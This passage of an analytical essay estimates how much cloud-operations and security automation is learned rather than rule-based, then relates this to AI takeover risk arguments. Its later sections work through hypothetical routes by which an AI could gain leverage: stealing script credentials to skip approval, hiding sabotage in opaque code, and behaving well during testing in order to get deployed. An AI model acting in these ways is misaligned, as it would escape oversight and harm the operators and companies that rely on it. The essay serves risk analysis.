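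Fewer of these decisions are adaptive in the strict sense. The scripts don't count, and neither do the agents' 5,000 actions, because the agents run with frozen weights. Whether the classifiers' responses count depends on how the company maintains the classifiers. Suppose 30,000 of the 45,000 responses come from a model that retrains every week on analysts' verdicts, and the other 15,000 come from one that changes only when the vendor ships a new version. The strictly adaptive share is then 3%. The broader definition also includes the agents' 0.5% if they keep notes on past incidents.

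The line between retraining a model and replacing it is blurry. A vendor that ships a newly trained model every week changes how its product maps inputs to decisions as often as a model that retrains itself weekly. It seems reasonable to call a product adaptive if new data regularly changes its behaviour without anyone deciding on a new version, but researchers counting adaptive products would have to state the rule they used.

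### Google's 48%

Google reported that jobs under Autopilot accounted for over 48% of the computing resources used across its machines in 2020. Machine learning controlled a smaller share, because the 48% covers three kinds of recommender: the moving-window rule, the learned method, and *custom recommenders*, which teams at Google supply for their own services.

Rzadca and colleagues don't publish the split between the two standard methods, but they report that custom recommenders managed 13% of the fleet's resources three months after becoming available. If that 13% was part of the 48% and hadn't changed, the two standard methods together managed about 35%. The learned method could have managed anywhere from almost none to almost all of that 35%.

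Custom recommenders could contain trained models too, but many probably didn't. Some teams had spent years refining the logic of their own autoscalers and wanted to keep it. The load on Google's file servers depends almost linearly on the total size of the files they hold, so a simple formula is enough.

Some evidence suggests that the learned method's share was substantial. Almost all of the 500 jobs that moved to Autopilot in one month went to the learned method, though those jobs were larger than average and many small jobs had moved earlier. Autopilot also chooses a recommender separately for memory and for processor time, and it uses a formula to set the number of copies, based on a target that the job's owner sets. A single job can therefore have a learned memory limit and a rule-based number of copies. A reasonable guess is that the learned method set memory limits for 10–30% of Google's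 resource use in 2020 and made fewer of the other scaling decisions.

All of that share, whatever its size, was adaptive in the strict sense. The figure is also more than six years old. Google was then making Autopilot the default for all jobs, so its coverage has probably grown, but that alone wouldn't change the balance between the rule and the learned method.

### Autoscaling outside Google

Most other organisations that scale services automatically use Kubernetes. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts the project, found that 82% of container users run it in production (CNCF (2026)). The monitoring company Datadog reports in *State of Containers and Serverless* that over 64% of its customers with Kubernetes used the horizontal autoscaler in the third quarter of 2025, up from about 55% in early 2024. Of those using the autoscaler, 47% used it in every cluster and 39% in most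 clusters.

Datadog measured this use directly, so its figures are more reliable than questionnaire answers. But they cover only Datadog's own customers, who use cloud services more than the average company does. The 64% is a share of organisations, so a company that autoscales one small service in one cluster counts as much as one that autoscales thousands of services.

The horizontal autoscaler follows a written formula, so its decisions are rule-based unless someone feeds the formula a learned forecast, usually through a custom metric. Datadog found that 80% of deployments with the autoscaler use only processor or memory measurements, 14% use only custom metrics, and 6% use both. Even if every custom metric were a trained model's forecast, 80% of the deployments would still be rule-based. The rule-based share is probably well above 90%, because Datadog's own examples of custom metrics,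 queue length and request rate, are plain measurements.

Karpenter and the older Cluster Autoscaler, which add and remove whole machines (nodes) in Kubernetes clusters, also follow written rules. In October 2025, about 34% of the nodes in Datadog's data were in clusters with Karpenter, and about 25% were in clusters with Cluster Autoscaler. Predictive scaling from Google Cloud and AWS uses trained models, but customers have to turn it on.

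Few organisations automate the setting of memory and processor limits, which Autopilot's learned method does. Cloud Native Now's *Datadog Report Details Increased Adoption of Containers* puts use of the Kubernetes vertical autoscaler, which also sets these limits, at under 1%. That article may be unreliable, since it puts use of the horizontal autoscaler at over 80%, while Datadog's *10 insights on real-world container use* puts it at just over half. But a very low figure would fit Datadog's more recent finding that most workloads use less than half of the memory and less than a quarter of the processor time they request. Outside Google, people still seem to set most of these limits themselves, and set them high.

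### Repairs at one operator

Malik's account of network repairs at Azure gives the only published figure that breaks down automated work by what made the decision. After eight months, 45% of runs were fully scripted, and the rest still involved a model. The system handles tens of thousands of incidents a month. If each incident leads to one run, even 20,000 incidents would mean about 11,000 runs a month involving a model at Azure alone.

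The learned share is therefore 55% when counted by run. It would be lower if counted by step, because rules now handle many of the steps in a hybrid run.

The 55% applies only to runs on this one platform, which began with agents and added scripts later. Most repair automation began with scripts and added agents later. The most common automatic repair in Kubernetes is restarting a program that fails its health check, which needs no model. In 2016, Google was already using conventional software to send thousands of machines a day to repair. Azure's older systems for failing servers, such as Narya, do learn which repair to choose, but they too handle only some of the faults in one company's cloud. If every automatic restart and replacement in the industry were counted, the learned share would be far below 55%.

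In Malik's figures, the share fell by 45 percentage points in eight months as the system turned successful runs into scripts.

### What SOCs report

For security operations, most of the evidence comes from surveys. In Crowley's survey of 444 respondents, 36% said AI or machine learning was a defined part of their SOC's operations, and another 43% used such tools outside any defined workflow, for a total of 79%. The rest worked where the tools were prohibited or weren't sure.

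These are shares of people, several of whom could work in the same SOC, but the SANS Institute's summary of the survey (2026) presents the 79% as a share of SOCs. A more serious problem is that the 79% includes uses that involve no automated decision, such as an analyst pasting a log entry into a chatbot and asking what it means. The 36% is closer to a count of learned automation, though a defined workflow could consist of a model that drafts ticket summaries.

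Security leaders in the survey ranked a lack of automation and orchestration among the biggest barriers to making full use of their SOC, just behind a lack of visibility across the organisation. The most common approach to threat hunting, the search for intruders who haven't set off an alarm, was partial automation with vendors' tools, at 38%. Crowley mentions SOAR as a technology that SOCs have already absorbed, but doesn't report how many SOCs run it or how many actions it takes. The survey therefore can't be used to compare learned responses with playbook responses.

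The survey probably understates how much SOCs rely on trained models for detection. Alerts from endpoint security software, which monitors individual computers, trigger a response at 86% of respondents' SOCs, more than any other source. Much of that software, including Microsoft Defender, uses trained models, so respondents who report no use of AI may well be regularly acting on alerts that a model generated.

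A second survey, by the organisation behind the SOC-CMM maturity model, covered about 200 SOCs between January and March 2026. The Hacker News (2026) published the survey's results in an article contributed by Conifers, a company that sells AI for SOCs. Use of AI agents had grown by 118% in a year, AI assistants by 145% and supervised machine learning by 96%.

The article doesn't give the levels behind these percentages. Growth of 118% could mean a rise from 5% of SOCs to 11%, or from 20% to 44%. The starting level can't have been above 46%, because the result would exceed 100%. By the same reasoning, no more than 51% of SOCs can have reported supervised learning the year before. That is implausibly low for actual use, given how long spam filters and malware detectors have relied on it. SOCs are probably reporting only the models they know about, and some of the growth may come from greater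 awareness.

Ampcus Cyber's *Unveiling the State of Global SOCs*, a summary of the 2025 survey, reports that about 40% of SOCs used generative AI for tasks such as writing reports and adding context to alerts. Only a small percentage automated their response to attacks. If most of that 40% used off-the-shelf language models, the 55% growth SOC-CMM found in the use of such models would bring the figure to about 62% in early 2026. Most of this use would still be writing and research, which take no action on any system.

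The two surveys also differ on how common it is to use vendors' AI tools without customising them. Crowley found that 38% of respondents do this, while SOC-CMM put the share at about 65% of SOCs. Different samples and wording could explain the gap, but its size suggests that neither figure is reliable to within 20 points.

### Why vendor surveys are weak evidence

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports much higher use of agents, with 67% of security professionals saying that their organisation used "agentic AI", for example for autonomous security operations. Darktrace sells AI security products and so benefits if customers believe adoption is widespread, but the survey answers themselves give a stronger reason to doubt the figure.

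In Darktrace's survey, 77% of respondents said their organisation used generative AI or large language models, but only 49% said it used deep learning or neural networks. Every large language model is a neural network, yet at least 21% of respondents reported using language models and denied using neural networks, even if everyone who was unsure about neural networks is counted as a language model user. People who make that mistake can't reliably tell an AI agent from a rule-based playbook with a chat interface. Darktrace suggests that some respondents misidentified the types of AI they use, and that executives may be more susceptible to vendors' hype.

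Answers also vary with the respondent's job. Among chief information security officers, 18% said AI in their SOC could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts, who are closer to the work. The question covers whether AI needs human approval to act, which is separate from how a decision is made. A written script can disable an account without approval, while an agent's recommendation may have to wait for it. The low figures therefore don't show that few decisions are learned, but the gap between the two groups suggests that at least one is wrong about what AI can do in its own SOC.

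### How many SOCs have agents

Gartner's estimate is far below Darktrace's. Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026) reports that Gartner put the market penetration of AI SOC agents at 1–5% in June 2026. AI assistants, which Gartner defines as generative features inside products that a SOC already owns, were at 20–50%. Dropzone AI sells an AI SOC agent and has no obvious reason to understate the market, so its report of such a low figure is more believable.

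Yet in Gartner's own survey from the year before, 42% of cybersecurity leaders said their organisations were piloting or using AI agents to detect and respond to threats, according to a passage quoted in MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025*.

Both figures could be accurate. The 42% includes pilots, which may cover one type of alert for a few weeks. The 1–5% covers only stand-alone systems that work across a SOC's tools, so it leaves out agents built into a single product. Gartner also warns of "agent washing", in which vendors call any feature with AI an agent, and it considers many of these features to be assistants. Leaders who bought such a feature would honestly answer that they use agents.

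Knowing that an organisation owns an agent isn't enough to tell what the agent decides. In a research note from October 2025, republished by the security company Sangfor, Gartner lists uses such as sorting alerts, summarising cases and suggesting searches. Some agents can also write a playbook for a specific incident and run it through connections to other systems. That response is a learned decision, even though a script carries it out, because nobody had written the steps before the incident. Gartner described the products' claimed benefits as mostly unproven.

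As a rough estimate, if 5% of SOCs had an agent and agents chose half of the automated responses in those SOCs, they would choose 2.5% of automated responses overall, assuming each SOC has about the same number. Large SOCs probably adopt agents earlier, which would raise the figure, but most agents probably choose far fewer than half of the responses, which would lower it.

### Estimates by domain

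The ranges below are judgements, and the evidence would support somewhat different ones. They count automated decisions across the industry in late 2026. The security ranges separate deciding that something is malicious from deciding how to respond, so that a single detector doesn't count twice.

| Domain | Learned share of automated decisions | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling and placement | 1–10% | Rising slowly |
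| Repair | 2–15% | Rising, but scripts hold it back |
| Detection | 40–80% | Rising slowly from a high level |
| Response | 1–10% | Rising quickly |

Few scaling and placement decisions are learned or adaptive, because Borg and Kubernetes place enormous numbers of tasks by written criteria and the standard Kubernetes autoscaler uses a formula. The share might be 5–20% when weighted by computing resources, since Google and Meta run learned methods on very large fleets. It is rising slowly because Kubernetes autoscaling is also spreading, which mostly adds rule-based decisions.

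Simple restarts keep down the learned or adaptive share of automated repair, while learned systems at the largest clouds and the newer agents raise it. More operators are adopting agents, but those that turn successful agent runs into scripts, as Malik's does, will lose part of the increase.

The range for detection is the widest because it depends heavily on what counts as a decision. Email filters judge every message that arrives, so trained models probably make most of the decisions if each verdict counts, but written detection rules have a larger share if only alerts that reach a SOC count. No survey reports the two counts separately.

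The estimate for response has the least direct evidence behind it. The lower end assumes that Gartner's penetration figure is about right and that most agents still only investigate. The upper end allows for agents inside larger products and for growth since the surveys closed in March. The use of agents is roughly doubling each year, so this estimate will go out of date first.

The strictly adaptive share is smaller than the learned share in every domain, but the gap varies. In scaling the two may be close, because Autopilot's learned method and Meta's forecaster both keep changing as new data arrives. In detection the gap depends on how often vendors retrain their models, which they seldom publish. In response the adaptive share is probably under 1%, because the growth comes from agents with frozen weights. If agents continue to spread faster than systems that retrain themselves, more automated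 decisions will be learned, but a smaller share of the learned ones will be adaptive.

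## What the difference does to estimates of an AI's leverage

The share of today's automation that is learned also matters to people who study catastrophic risk from AI. Several of their arguments depend on how strong a position an AI system would start from, but different kinds of automation are relevant to different arguments, so no single share settles them.

### Why people estimate leverage

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources that would let an AI dominate the world completely. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, quotes this definition and adds a lower bar, a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to threaten a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more, whether or not the AI ends up in charge. Control of cloud and security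 software alone falls far short of world domination, but it is more relevant to the lower bar because so many other services run on the cloud.

Sotala's earlier *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) makes the most direct case for worrying about embedded leverage. Companies automate work to save money and reduce errors. Systems that began as simple tools get upgrades and more responsibilities, until they run large parts of society. If one of them then became far more capable, it would already hold a good deal of power. In IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the AI seeks this position deliberately, building trust until people depend on it for infrastructure and security. Cost and speed are enough to explain the spread of automation so far, without any such plan.

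*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the risk into six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan well and understand how power works; (2) people have strong incentives to build and use them; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive; (4) some of the systems in use seek power and do great damage; (5) together they permanently disempower humanity; and (6) that amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to over 10% a year later.

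Embedded leverage matters mainly for the step from seeking power to getting it, which Carlsmith expects to be difficult. An AI might have to stay hidden, break into other systems, and find money and computing power. Other things being equal, it could control automated infrastructure much more easily than infrastructure that needs human labour. Cloud and security automation could reduce several of these obstacles. Schedulers allocate computing power, a SOC's tools affect which alerts people see, and a system with valid credentials doesn't need to break in.

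*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that requires no power-seeking. Economies and states have served people's interests partly because they couldn't run without people's work. Competition pushes companies to hand decisions to AI, because those that insist on close human oversight fall behind. As people become less necessary, they lose influence, even if every AI system does what its owner asked. The paper suggests tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

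What an estimate should count depends on the argument. In Carlsmith's argument, a rule-based script matters if an AI could take over its controls, so the estimate should count actuators and credentials. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on who makes the decisions. A restart script carries out an engineer's decision, so it leaves people with most of their influence, although it removes the engineer who might have refused a particular restart.

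*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside people's gradual loss of influence. Operations work gives some reason to doubt that delegation to AI only increases. At Malik's network operator, almost half of the runs moved from agents to scripts. But models had worked out the procedures in many of those scripts, so people didn't regain all the influence over those runs.

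### Four ways to gain influence

A model's influence is most obvious when it makes the decision. It has to be running at the time, receive data about the incident, and either have permission to use the actuator or pass its choice to software that has that permission. Microsoft's attack disruption works this way when it disables an account based on its models' confidence. The list of permitted actions and caps on how often the model can act limit what it can do, and people can limit the effect of a mistake by undoing it quickly. The model's influence ends when the team withdraws the permission.

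A model that *supplies an input* needs no permission to act on anything, only a rule that reads its output, as Meta's autoscaling rule reads a demand forecast. The rule's bounds are the main limit on the model's influence. Meta lets a service lose at most 5% of its servers per half-hour, but these cuts compound, so if the forecasts stayed far too low, 1,000 servers would shrink to about 600 in five hours. Engineers would probably notice the overload well before then. AWS bounds the same kind of input more tightly by letting a forecast add servers but never remove them.

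A person can also function like an automated rule by routinely following an AI's advice. Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a company, but whose advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. This system would look harmless from a list of its permissions. How often people reject its advice would be more informative, though a low rate could just mean that the advice is good.

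A model that *writes or edits the rule* needs a way to get it into production, usually a reviewer's approval or permission to change the files where scripts are kept. AlphaEvolve gained influence over Borg this way. Review and testing limit what gets in, and the rule's place in the larger system limits what it can do afterwards. The influence can outlast the model, but it is fixed once the rule is written, so the model can't use it to respond to later events it didn't anticipate.

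That makes readability important. In another of Sotala's scenarios, a strategy AI at Google writes code that is hard to understand and quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects. An AI could hide sabotage much more easily in a troubleshooting graph with 10,000 nodes than in the Borg formula, which is seven lines long and has almost no room for it.

Finally, a model can *replace the rule*. The actuator and the permissions already exist, so someone only has to connect the model to them. Microsoft's Deoxys replaced a written rule and chooses between the same two repairs. Until a model is in place, the main limit is the work of getting it approved. After that, it has the same limits as any other model that makes decisions.

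A script that a model could replace gives the model no influence today, so strictly speaking it isn't embedded leverage yet, but it indicates how fast leverage could grow. Carlsmith's point about automated infrastructure mostly concerns this potential. But an AI that stole a script's credentials would skip the approval process, so the security of the credentials would matter more than the caution of the operations team.

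### Counting all automation as AI

Counting every automated action as an AI decision overstates AI's leverage, because a fixed script gives a model no discretion. In the hypothetical month of a million actions, this count would attribute 20 times as many decisions to AI as models made. Human-written rules produced most of the actions, and a model could have changed those only by altering a rule's input, editing the rule or replacing it.

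Counting rule-based automation as AI inflates estimates of an AI's leverage most in scheduling, scaling and simple restarts, where automation is oldest and most common. A company that has used scripts for 20 years can look more exposed to AI than a start-up that recently gave an AI agent full access to its servers.

Counting all automation as AI can also make people complacent, because automation has been running much of Google's infrastructure since before 2016 without a catastrophe. That experience is mostly with written rules, so it is good evidence about how Borg behaves but very weak evidence about how an agent with the same permissions would behave.

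### Counting only agents

Counting only the decisions that agents make has the opposite problem. It leaves out forecasts, detector scores and the rules that models wrote, and it doesn't show how far the effects of a small output can spread once scripts act on it.

The AWS outage of October 2025 involved no AI, but it shows how a model whose permissions look narrow could cause widespread disruption. Rule-based automation spread the effects of one service's missing address records, and the disruption continued for hours after engineers had restored them. A model allowed to edit only those records could have set off the same chain of failures.

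Security playbooks could amplify an error across companies. Suppose 400 companies' playbooks read verdicts from the same threat-intelligence service and automatically isolate any computer that holds a malicious file. If the service's model wrongly flagged part of an accounting program that each company has on 25 computers, that one error would cut off 10,000 computers. A count of agent decisions would include none of this, and a count of learned decisions might include only the single verdict. The effect depends mostly on how the playbooks are written. If each one required approval before isolating a computer, an analyst at each company would review the verdict first.

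An agent count also doesn't reflect how little engineering it can take to replace a script with an agent. A team can put an agent in charge of AWS's disk-enlarging runbook by changing only what calls the runbook, which is much less work than building it and connecting it to the disks.

### What slows replacement

Engineering is seldom the only obstacle. Purchasing and approvals can take far longer than the engineering, as they did in the Stevens field trial. A cautious team would give an agent a new role with narrow permissions and spend time deciding which ones to include.

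A hurried team might let the agent inherit the script's role, which can allow far more than the script does. For example, a script that deletes temporary files might run under a role that can delete anything on the disk. The broad role does little harm while the script deletes files from only one folder, but an agent with the same role could delete the customer database. The agent would have much more discretion than the script with the same permissions, so a review that checked only for new permissions would miss the change.

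Testing causes more delay, especially for rare events. If a system has a probability *p* of failing on each run, the chance that it gets through *n* runs without a failure is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs on average has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. A team that wants to be 95% confident that an agent fails less often than that therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs. A repair that comes up 500 times a week would reach that number in six weeks, while one that comes up 20 times a week would take almost three years.

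If teams insisted on this standard, models would replace scripts quickly for frequent, minor actions and slowly for rare, serious ones. But teams may well accept a lower standard. Malik's operator requires 60 successful runs before it fully scripts a playbook, and that many would rule out only failure rates above about 5% with the same confidence.

The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in testing. Carlsmith doubts this for advanced systems that plan, because one with the goal of being deployed would have a reason to behave well while people were checking. Test runs without failures are good evidence that a system is not error-prone, but even a large number of them is much weaker evidence that it is not deceptive.

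### The case that adoption is slow

Obstacles like these are central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it and getting people to change how they work. The last usually takes decades. Electric generators, for example, had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their staff.

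Adoption is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 applications that use predictions to make decisions about people and found that most relied on simple regression models. They argue that a system has to work reliably in less critical tasks before an organisation trusts it with consequential decisions. A system that takes instructions too literally would fail early and be redesigned.

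They also think people have many ways to stay in control without approving every action, since they expect such approvals to turn into rubber-stamping. Some of these ways come from ordinary engineering, such as giving software only the access it needs, making actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold. Stock markets strengthened their circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

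Much of the evidence from cloud operations fits this view. Kubernetes scales by a formula, Meta forecasts demand with linear regression, and the large platforms leave prediction off until a customer asks for it. Azure grants its network agents authority one category of incident at a time, based on their performance.

One reason to expect faster adoption here is that cloud companies have already spent 20 years turning manual procedures into software that other software can call. An AI system that takes over a runbook can use the interfaces engineers built for scripts, whereas one that takes over a hospital's triage has to fit into the work of nurses and doctors. The rapid growth of agents in SOCs is consistent with this, though the base it started from is uncertain.

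Simple models can also have large effects. Meta's regression has no goals and can't plan, so it poses none of the danger that Carlsmith describes. But it helps determine how many servers run across the company, and a systematic error could affect all of them. The simplicity of today's models therefore counts strongly against arguments about power-seeking, but less strongly against arguments about accidents. It is also weak evidence about what kind of system will do the same job in two years.

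Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to get around any safeguard that is expensive enough. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that races to cut corners on safety have been very common in industry, but point out that regulation ended many of them by making companies pay for the harm. They also note that the self-driving car companies with poor safety records mostly lost. Carlsmith takes a position in between. Drug companies also compete hard without a collapse in safety, Carlsmith observes, but whether AI will be similar is an empirical question.

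Liability works best when people can trace the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where it is fairly easy to blame a product for a crash, with social media, where researchers still argue over the effects. A single SOC faces both easily traced and hard-to-trace harms. If an agent isolates a healthy payroll server, the finance department complains within the hour and the log shows that the agent did it. If it wrongly closes an alert as harmless, an intruder may stay for months, and investigators may never find out which of several missed signs was decisive. Fear of liability should therefore slow the automation of containment more than that of closing alerts, though closing alerts may be the more dangerous task to delegate.

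Security teams also compete with attackers, who answer to no regulator. A company that waits for a person to approve its response to ransomware accepts more damage in every attack. This pressure is probably the strongest reason to expect adoption in security to be faster than the historical average.

The normal-technology view makes separate claims about slow adoption and safety. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay replying to a critic named Thompson, notes that many readers accept the economic half of the view but reject the half about safety. The economic half rests on how slowly technology spreads, while the safety half rests on *resilience*, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is catastrophic. If agents took over cloud operations next year, that would count against the economic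 prediction for one industry, but the argument for resilience would still hold and would become more urgent.

In the most recent statement of the view, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give more weight to AI's abilities. They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still expect people and organisations to set the pace of change. They also see a widening gap between tasks where software can check the answer and open-ended ones. Operations work includes both, since it is easy to verify that a server answers its health check but harder to verify that an intruder has left the network. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, agents will take over repairs with clear tests well before they take over investigations.

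### When the model is switched off

Dependence gives a system a different kind of leverage, which comes from what people would lose by removing it. Even a system with almost no discretion can have a lot of this leverage. A company can remove the model that wrote its scripts and the finished scripts will keep running, but if it removes live agents it relies on, their work stops until people or another system can take over.

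That loss can be estimated from the roughly 11,000 runs a month that still involve a model at Malik's operator. If each would take an engineer half an hour, replacing the models would take 5,500 hours a month, or about 34 full-time engineers. A large cloud company could afford that many, but it might not be able to find them by the following morning, because they would need to know the network well.

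Skills are the harder part of the problem. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to stop investing in human abilities once a task looks likely to be automated, before the automation is finished. In a SOC, junior analysts learn by working through routine alerts. If agents take those alerts, the company may have no senior analysts to fall back on ten years later. Scripts can erode skills too, so some of this dependence would exist without AI.

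Written assurances that people remain in charge are poor evidence that they do. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes real human fallback from fallback that exists only in manuals. With real fallback, explicit triggers return control to people, and operators know who can shut the AI off. Staff practise a manual procedure, and managers have watched them keep the system within safe limits without the AI. The post is about systems that people might be unable to run for more than 72 hours.

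A cloud team could test an estimate of its agents' leverage by turning them off for a day and measuring how repair times change. The test would have to include some difficult incidents, because a quiet day would make the team look better able to work without the agents than it is.

A company could also switch to another vendor's model. That makes it less dependent on one model, but it would still rely on AI, and the team would need to repeat much of its testing. In an emergency, the team might skip the testing, and a temporary replacement could end up with permissions that no test had justified.

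### One model in many companies

When many companies use the same model, they can all fail at once. Suppose 1,000 companies let a model respond to the same type of alert, and each has a 1% chance of a harmful response. On average, ten companies will be harmed. If the failures are independent, the number will nearly always be between 1 and 20. If all the companies share a model that makes the same choice everywhere, there is a 99% chance that none is harmed and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are.

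Real cases fall somewhere between these extremes. For *n* companies, a failure probability *p* and a correlation *r* between any two companies' failures, the typical spread around the average is:

standard deviation = √(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*])

The spread is about 3 companies with no correlation, 32 with a correlation of just 0.1, and about 99 with complete correlation. The average is ten in every case, so an estimate that reports only the expected harm would miss the difference. The difference matters because a vendor's support team can help ten customers at once but not 1,000.

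The value of *r* for real operations agents is unknown. Differences in permissions, approval gates and local data should lower it, as should the randomness in a language model's choices. But randomness doesn't protect against a mistake the model makes every time, or against an attacker who plants the same misleading text in every company's logs.

Sharing a component causes correlated mistakes, whether or not the component is learned, as Microsoft's mistaken email quarantines showed. But language models make the sharing harder to see. A company could buy security products from two vendors so that one would catch the other's mistakes, without knowing that both use the same model.

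Carlsmith notes that the safety of AI systems can be correlated even when their developers don't coordinate, for instance because making them safe turns out to be easy or hard for everyone. If a widely used model had aims of its own, its copies might act alike without communicating. Many small positions in different companies could then add up to more leverage than someone would estimate from any one of them.

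Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an AI agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, and that its maker going out of business afterwards would be little comfort. They regard the concentration of power as the larger problem and recommend decentralisation. For operations teams, that could mean using one model to act and another to check its actions, and updating the two at different times.

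### What to report instead of a total

An estimate of embedded leverage should list the decisions that models make while running, with the permitted actions and the number of people each can affect. It should separately list the inputs that models supply to rules, with the bounds those rules set. Rules that models wrote belong in a third list, since they keep working without the model. A fourth list should cover scripts that a model could take over, with the breadth of their permissions and the testing a replacement would have to pass. Dependence and sharing apply to all four lists.

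Four systems show why a sum would mean little:

| System | What the model does | Limit on a bad output | If the model is switched off | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borg's scoring formula | Wrote part of the rule | Can waste capacity, but can't choose an unsuitable machine | Nothing changes | Google's data centres |
| Meta's demand forecast | Supplies an input | Can remove at most 5% of a service's servers per half-hour | The rule needs another forecast | Meta's services |
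| Microsoft's attack disruption | Makes decisions | Can contain accounts and devices, and staff can undo it | Analysts contain attackers themselves | Many organisations |
| Azure's network agents | Make decisions and help produce scripts | Can repair a capped number of devices | Finished scripts continue, and other runs stop or stall | One cloud operator |

The Borg formula affects more machines than anything else in the table, while the network agents affect far fewer devices but have the most discretion. Combining reach and discretion into one estimate requires deciding how much each counts, which depends on the risk being considered. For accidents, reach and sharing deserve the most weight. Discretion, credentials and replaceable scripts matter more under Carlsmith's argument, and live decisions and dependence matter more under Kulveit and colleagues'.
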